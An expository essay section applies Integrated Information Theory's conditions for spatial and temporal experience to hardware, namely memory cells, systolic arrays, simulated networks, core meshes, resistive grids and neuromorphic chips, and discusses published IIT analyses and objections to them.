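Engineers know how a chip's parts connect, unlike a brain's, because they designed the chip. Many chips consist of identical cells in rows and columns, much like the sheets of units in the model of space. If IIT's accounts of space and time are right, a chip's wiring should help show whether the chip could support an experience of extension or flow.

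However, nobody seems to have unfolded a real chip array. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers have computed IIT's quantities only for toy networks of two-state units, not for any realistic model of a physical system. A verdict on a particular chip therefore has to be inferred from the theory's rules and the small models. A chip that met every condition would be a candidate for experience only if IIT is true.

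### What an array would need

The model of space and the theory's general rules suggest five conditions for an array to have an extended structure:

1. Neighbouring units physically affect each other in both directions, so changing the state of one changes the probabilities for the other.
2. Each unit also affects its own next state.
3. Groups of neighbouring units have causes and effects that their members do not have separately.
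4. The array is a complex or lies within one.
5. All of this holds at the grain at which φs is highest.

For flow, the links must also be clearly stronger in one direction than the other. A slight difference may not be enough, since weights of 0.5 and 0.2 would not have separated the cause and effect of the pair bc in the row for time.

Without the second condition, the order of the units changes. Suppose the row of eight units had no self-links. C would affect B and D, and D would affect C and E. C and D would have no joint effect because they share no target, but C and E would have a joint effect because both affect D. The structure would then join every second unit instead of neighbours.

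Tononi and Boly add the restriction that a component can serve only one unit of a complex, either as part of that unit or by relaying its influence. This excludes a lot of hardware, because chips save space and power by using the same circuits for many purposes.

A unit's position on a chip doesn't matter in itself. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, note that the substrate of an experience may not follow spatial boundaries in any simple way. For example, engineers can lay out a ring of eight processors, numbered 0 to 7, in the order 0, 7, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4, so that no link crosses the whole chip. Processors 7 and 1 then lie side by side with no link between them. Conversely, one could scatter the units of a grid across a circuit board without changing the grid's Φ-structure, as long as the links worked as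 before.

The table applies the conditions to four kinds of array.

| Array | Two-way links | Self-influence | Joint causes and effects | One complex at the right grain | Unequal two-way links, for flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or image sensor | Fails, apart from leakage | Holds | Fails, apart from leakage | Probably fails | Fails |
| Systolic array | Fails | Depends on the design | Holds for some groups | Fails for the array alone | Fails |
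| Mesh of processor cores | Holds for the wiring; depends on the program for the cores | Holds | Unknown | Probably fails | Unknown |
| Resistive grid or coupled oscillators | Holds | Holds | Probably holds | Unknown | Usually fails |

### Memory cells and image sensors

A memory chip stores each bit in a cell where a horizontal wire crosses a vertical one. In static memory, the core of each cell is a pair of inverters that maintain the bit by holding each other in opposite states. In an image sensor, each pixel builds up charge while light falls on it. Circuits at the edge of the array select cells and read them out.

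Neighbouring cells in both arrays are designed not to influence one another, although the arrays are orderly and the pixels mirror the order of places in the scene. In IIT's terms, an image sensor is therefore a map rather than a grid, so a camera can record the night sky without having anything that corresponds to the sky's extendedness.

Real cells can affect their neighbours. Repeatedly switching one row of a dynamic memory chip, which stores bits as charge, can disturb the bits in adjacent rows, and an overfull pixel can spill charge into the pixels around it. IIT counts such influences even if the designer did not intend them, but they are normally very weak. If cutting a leak changed a cell's chance of keeping its bit by one in a million, the φs of the cell and its neighbour together would be at most about 0.0000014 under IIT 4.0. A single reliable cell has a φs of nearly 1, so the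 array would split into single cells.

The revised formula of Mayner and colleagues complicates this comparison because it limits φs to almost zero for a cell that almost never loses its bit. The limit is higher for a million such cells, because an error is more likely somewhere among them than in any one cell. Over a short interval, even a faint leak might therefore make a large set more integrated than a single cell.

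But the theory also determines the interval. Over an interval long enough that a cell has only a 74% chance of still holding its bit, the cell alone could reach a φs of about 0.43. Separate cells would then probably have the highest φs again, unless the leaks also became important over that interval.

### Systolic arrays

AI accelerators often contain a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic circuits that passes numbers along in step with a clock. In a common design, each cell stores one weight of a neural network. At every tick, the cell takes an input from its left-hand neighbour and a running sum from the cell above. It multiplies the input by its weight, adds the result to the sum, and passes the input to the right and the new sum down. The finished sums come out at the bottom. This lets the chip multiply large tables of numbers without going back to memory at every step.

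The cells are physically linked to their neighbours, and an input and a running sum can jointly affect the next sum. But a number in one cell can affect only cells to its right and below it, so no effect returns to that cell. The φs of the array alone is therefore zero, as in any one-way system.

Moving data in both directions would not necessarily raise φs above zero. In some older systolic designs, the inputs move one way and the running sums move the other. The inputs change the sums, but the sums never change the inputs. One part of the hardware only sends and the other only receives, so φs is still zero.

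A whole accelerator is harder to judge because it stores the results in a buffer and may later feed them back into the array, creating a loop. As the ring of six copying units showed, a loop can be integrated even if every link in it points the same way. But this loop passes through shared memory and control circuits, so it doesn't give neighbouring cells two-way influence on each other.

Despite its clear direction, the array does not seem to be a candidate for flow, because it lacks the directed grid's weaker backward links. Without them, it resembles the delay line that feeds the grid.

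### A computer that simulates four units

A programmer can easily write software in which every simulated unit affects its neighbours in both directions. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared a small network with a simple computer simulating it, to test whether a simulation has the Φ-structure of the system it simulates.

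The network has four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units and stores its program in memory, like an ordinary computer. Four of its units, the data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated state, and other registers hold the network's rules. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the state with the rules to find the next state. Buffers hold the result until the clock allows the data registers to change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the network, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the network indefinitely.

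According to Marshall and colleagues' summary, the four gates form a single complex with a high Φ for their number, while the computer as a whole has a φs of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) mentions the memory registers and the clock among the parts that have some integration of their own.

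The researchers then changed the network to one that follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The structure of the four-unit network changed substantially, but the computer's structures stayed small and nearly the same. Albantakis and colleagues had made a similar point with three circuits that count eight coins, as an electronic tollbooth might. The circuits have the same transitions between overall states but different Φ-structures.

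Marshall and colleagues also found no match at coarser grains, where a simulated unit might correspond to a larger group of gates over eight updates, just as a neuron consists of many molecules. The computer's own units don't line up with the simulated ones, and its bottlenecks prevent a highly integrated whole. The restriction on shared components helps explain this. P′ influences the next state of Q′ through the multiplexer, but every other simulated unit also acts through the multiplexer, which can serve only one of them.

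The same reasoning applies to a program that simulates the row of eight units used to explain space. In the row, C affects D through a link between them. In the computer, C and D are stored bits, and the same circuits calculate the effect of every unit on every other. Loading the scrambled network instead would change some stored bits but none of the wiring. Under IIT, a computer that simulates a grid therefore does not count as a grid.

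### Objections to the comparison

Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that such comparisons do not settle whether a simulated brain could be conscious. If consciousness depends on how causes are organised, a computer might really have that organisation, whatever people call the program. Someone who denies this has to identify the structure that is missing.

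Findlay and colleagues identify a structure, the Φ-structure, so the disagreement is about whether it is the right one. Kanai and Ma agree that matching inputs and outputs is not enough. They also want the internal states to be real divisions in the machine and to respond in the right way when someone interferes with them.

The 117-unit computer partly meets this demand. P′ is a physical register, and if someone flips it at the start of a simulated step, the simulated network should continue as the real one would after the same change to P. A functionalist could therefore say that the relevant causal relations are present at the level of the registers. IIT rejects this because of its rules about grain and shared components, and someone who doubts those rules has little reason to accept the conclusion. The result follows from IIT and is not separate evidence that computers lack experience.

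*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues against IIT's position with another thought experiment, in which artificial parts replace a person's neurons one by one. Under IIT, the effect on the spatial grids in the visual cortex would depend on the type of replacement. If each neuron were replaced by its own device with the same physical connections, the grid might survive. If one fast computer calculated the activity of all the neurons, the grid would be gone, although the person would behave as before. It seems odd that having the neurons share a circuit should change how space feels so much, but that alone doesn't refute the theory.

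The scope of the result is also uncertain, because the calculation covers one idealised computer. Marshall and colleagues say that this computer can be enlarged to any size without changing its simple structure, and they extend the conclusion to standard digital computers. Modern processors have many more internal loops, so the wider conclusion relies on an argument about modular parts and bottlenecks.

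IIT itself raises a more technical problem. The original network follows fixed rules that allow only one possible next state, so its φs at the level of gates would be zero under the formula of Mayner and colleagues, like the computer's. The published contrast would then disappear at that level, and someone would have to repeat the comparison with less predictable gates. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to both a network and a different kind of computer that simulates it.

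### Meshes of processor cores

Some chips contain dozens or hundreds of processor cores in a grid. Each core has a router with channels to the routers above, below, left and right, and messages hop from router to router to their destination. The physical links run in both directions, and each core's memory affects what it does next, so this layout looks more likely to meet the conditions than a systolic array.

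But it is unclear what the units would be. A core counts as a unit only if it is integrated enough internally, and the 117-unit computer suggests that a core would instead split into registers and other small circuits. The channels between cores are also narrow compared with the wiring inside each core, so a "fault line" would probably run around each one.

The pattern of influence between cores also differs from the pattern of wires. A message crossing the chip passes through many routers but may not change anything in the cores along the way. Depending on the program, a core may strongly affect a distant core without affecting its neighbour.

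The routers are a better candidate for a grid. When a router's buffer is full, the neighbour sending to it has to wait, so the receiver can affect the sender as well as the other way round. Whether groups of routers have irreducible causes and effects would depend on the details of their circuits.

A mesh could also simulate a grid with one core for each unit, with neighbouring cores exchanging their states at every step. This would avoid passing everything through one processor and would resemble a physical grid more closely than the computer of Findlay and colleagues does. Each simulated unit would still be a small computer that needed many clock ticks for one step. Without a calculation, it is hard to rule out that a coarser grain would qualify, though this is less likely because each core probably lacks integration.

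### Resistive grids and coupled oscillators

Analogue circuits resemble the computed models much more closely. In the late 1980s, Misha Mahowald and Carver Mead built a "silicon retina", a chip that responds to light somewhat like the first layers of the eye. Each light sensor feeds a node in a sheet of resistors, and each node connects to six neighbours. Voltages spread through the sheet and produce a local average of the image. The chip compares each sensor's signal with this average, so edges stand out and uniform areas fade.

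A resistor lets the two nodes it connects affect each other. Each node stores charge, so its present voltage affects its next one. The first two conditions therefore hold. Neighbouring nodes act on shared targets, as in the row for space, which makes joint causes and effects likely. The light sensors would probably lie outside any complex, because they drive the sheet but receive little or nothing back.

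The grain is less certain. In an idealised row of nodes with no light input, R is the resistance between neighbours and C is the capacitance of each node, the charge it stores per volt. The product RC is a length of time. Solving the equation for the spread of charge gives the share that each earlier voltage contributes to a node's voltage.

| Time elapsed | The node itself | Each neighbour | Each node two places away |
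|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × RC | 83% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 × RC | 31% | 22% | 9% |

Over very short intervals, each node mostly copies its own previous state, like the units in the computed rows that would split up under IIT 4.0. Over long intervals, the light on the sensors determines the voltages, and the sheet's earlier state hardly matters. If the sheet is ever a complex, it is probably over intermediate intervals. Unlike a grid in the cortex, it has no larger system around it to hold it together.

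Voltages also vary continuously, whereas IIT's calculation needs separate states. Barrett and colleagues explain that the calculation treats all states as equally likely, which is impossible for a continuous quantity without hard limits. A chip's power supply sets rough limits, so this may be less of a problem for a silicon retina than for a neuron. But someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the range, and Barrett and colleagues are not sure that the results stay finite as the number of states grows.

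Coupled-oscillator chips avoid part of this problem. Each cell is a small circuit that switches back and forth, and links between neighbours pull them into step or push them out of step. A reference signal can give each oscillator two stable timings, which serve as its two states. The links run both ways, each oscillator's timing depends partly on its earlier timing, and electrical noise makes more than one next state possible. Of the designs considered here, this is perhaps the closest to the row of ON and OFF units.

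Neither design normally meets the extra condition for flow. An ordinary resistor conducts equally well both ways, and the links in oscillator chips for optimisation are usually equally strong both ways. One could make a resistive row directed by giving each node more capacitance than the one before it, because a node with more capacitance responds less to its neighbour. But to reproduce the ratio of 0.6 to 0.1 along seven nodes, the seventh would need 46,656 times the capacitance of the first. It would be much easier to join each pair of neighbours with two amplifiers, a strong one in one direction and a weak one in the other.

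The fourth condition is the main uncertainty for all these circuits. Tononi and Koch suspected that ordinary computers break into many small complexes because digital circuits have few inputs and outputs per element. But a unit in the row for space has at most three inputs, including one from itself. If so few connections disqualify a computer, they may also disqualify the row, and the rough checks of its φs also suggest this. Tononi and Boly call for dense connections, so a chip whose cells each have four or six neighbours might have the right pattern of links but too few of them.

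### What IIT's authors say about neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of nervous systems, such as having many simple units that work in parallel and communicate by brief pulses. IIT's authors have long treated them differently from ordinary computers. According to *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, Tononi and Koch claimed that a neuromorphic device with connections and dynamics similar to the brain's would be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) likewise allows that a silicon brain could be conscious if it met all of IIT's postulates and had a causal structure very similar to that of our brains.

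These claims are about an ideal device and don't show that any existing chip qualifies. Tononi and Boly accept that a machine made of non-organic parts could be conscious, but only if both the whole and its units are irreducible in the required way. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues exclude "fully neuromorphic" and quantum computers from their conclusions about digital machines.

The label "neuromorphic" also covers very different circuits. Some digital chips store the states of many artificial neurons in memory and use one circuit to update them in turn. Neighbouring neurons in the network may then have no wire between them, and the shared circuit raises the same problem as the multiplexer. Other chips give each neuron its own analogue circuit, which fits IIT's conditions better, though pulses between neurons may still travel over shared channels.

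Marshall and colleagues propose to model a neuromorphic computer and work out its complexes while it simulates a small network. They mention BrainScaleS, a European platform built around analogue neuron circuits, as a practical way to run such simulations. The hardware might have little structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the simulation, or a rich structure that matches it. In the second case, a chip with grid-like wiring could support the same kind of spatial structure whether it was recognising faces or translating a sentence.

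The calculation will be difficult because neuromorphic chips have many parallel connections and lack the bottlenecks of an ordinary computer. The 117-unit computer has about 10³⁵ possible states, but its bottlenecks allowed the researchers to take shortcuts. A neuromorphic chip would require the full calculation. Marshall and colleagues want to test only the most promising states and cuts, estimate φs from samples, and measure the errors of these approximations on networks small enough to calculate exactly. They also need a way to compare two Φ-structures that doesn't depend on how the units are named.

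They don't expect much trouble obtaining the table of probabilities, since a chip's design already specifies how its parts respond. This is true for a diagram of logic gates or model neurons. But a real gate consists of transistors, which have a great deal of physical structure inside them. IIT requires a search through all those levels, as well as through larger groups of gates and longer intervals, and Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has investigated how to do this.
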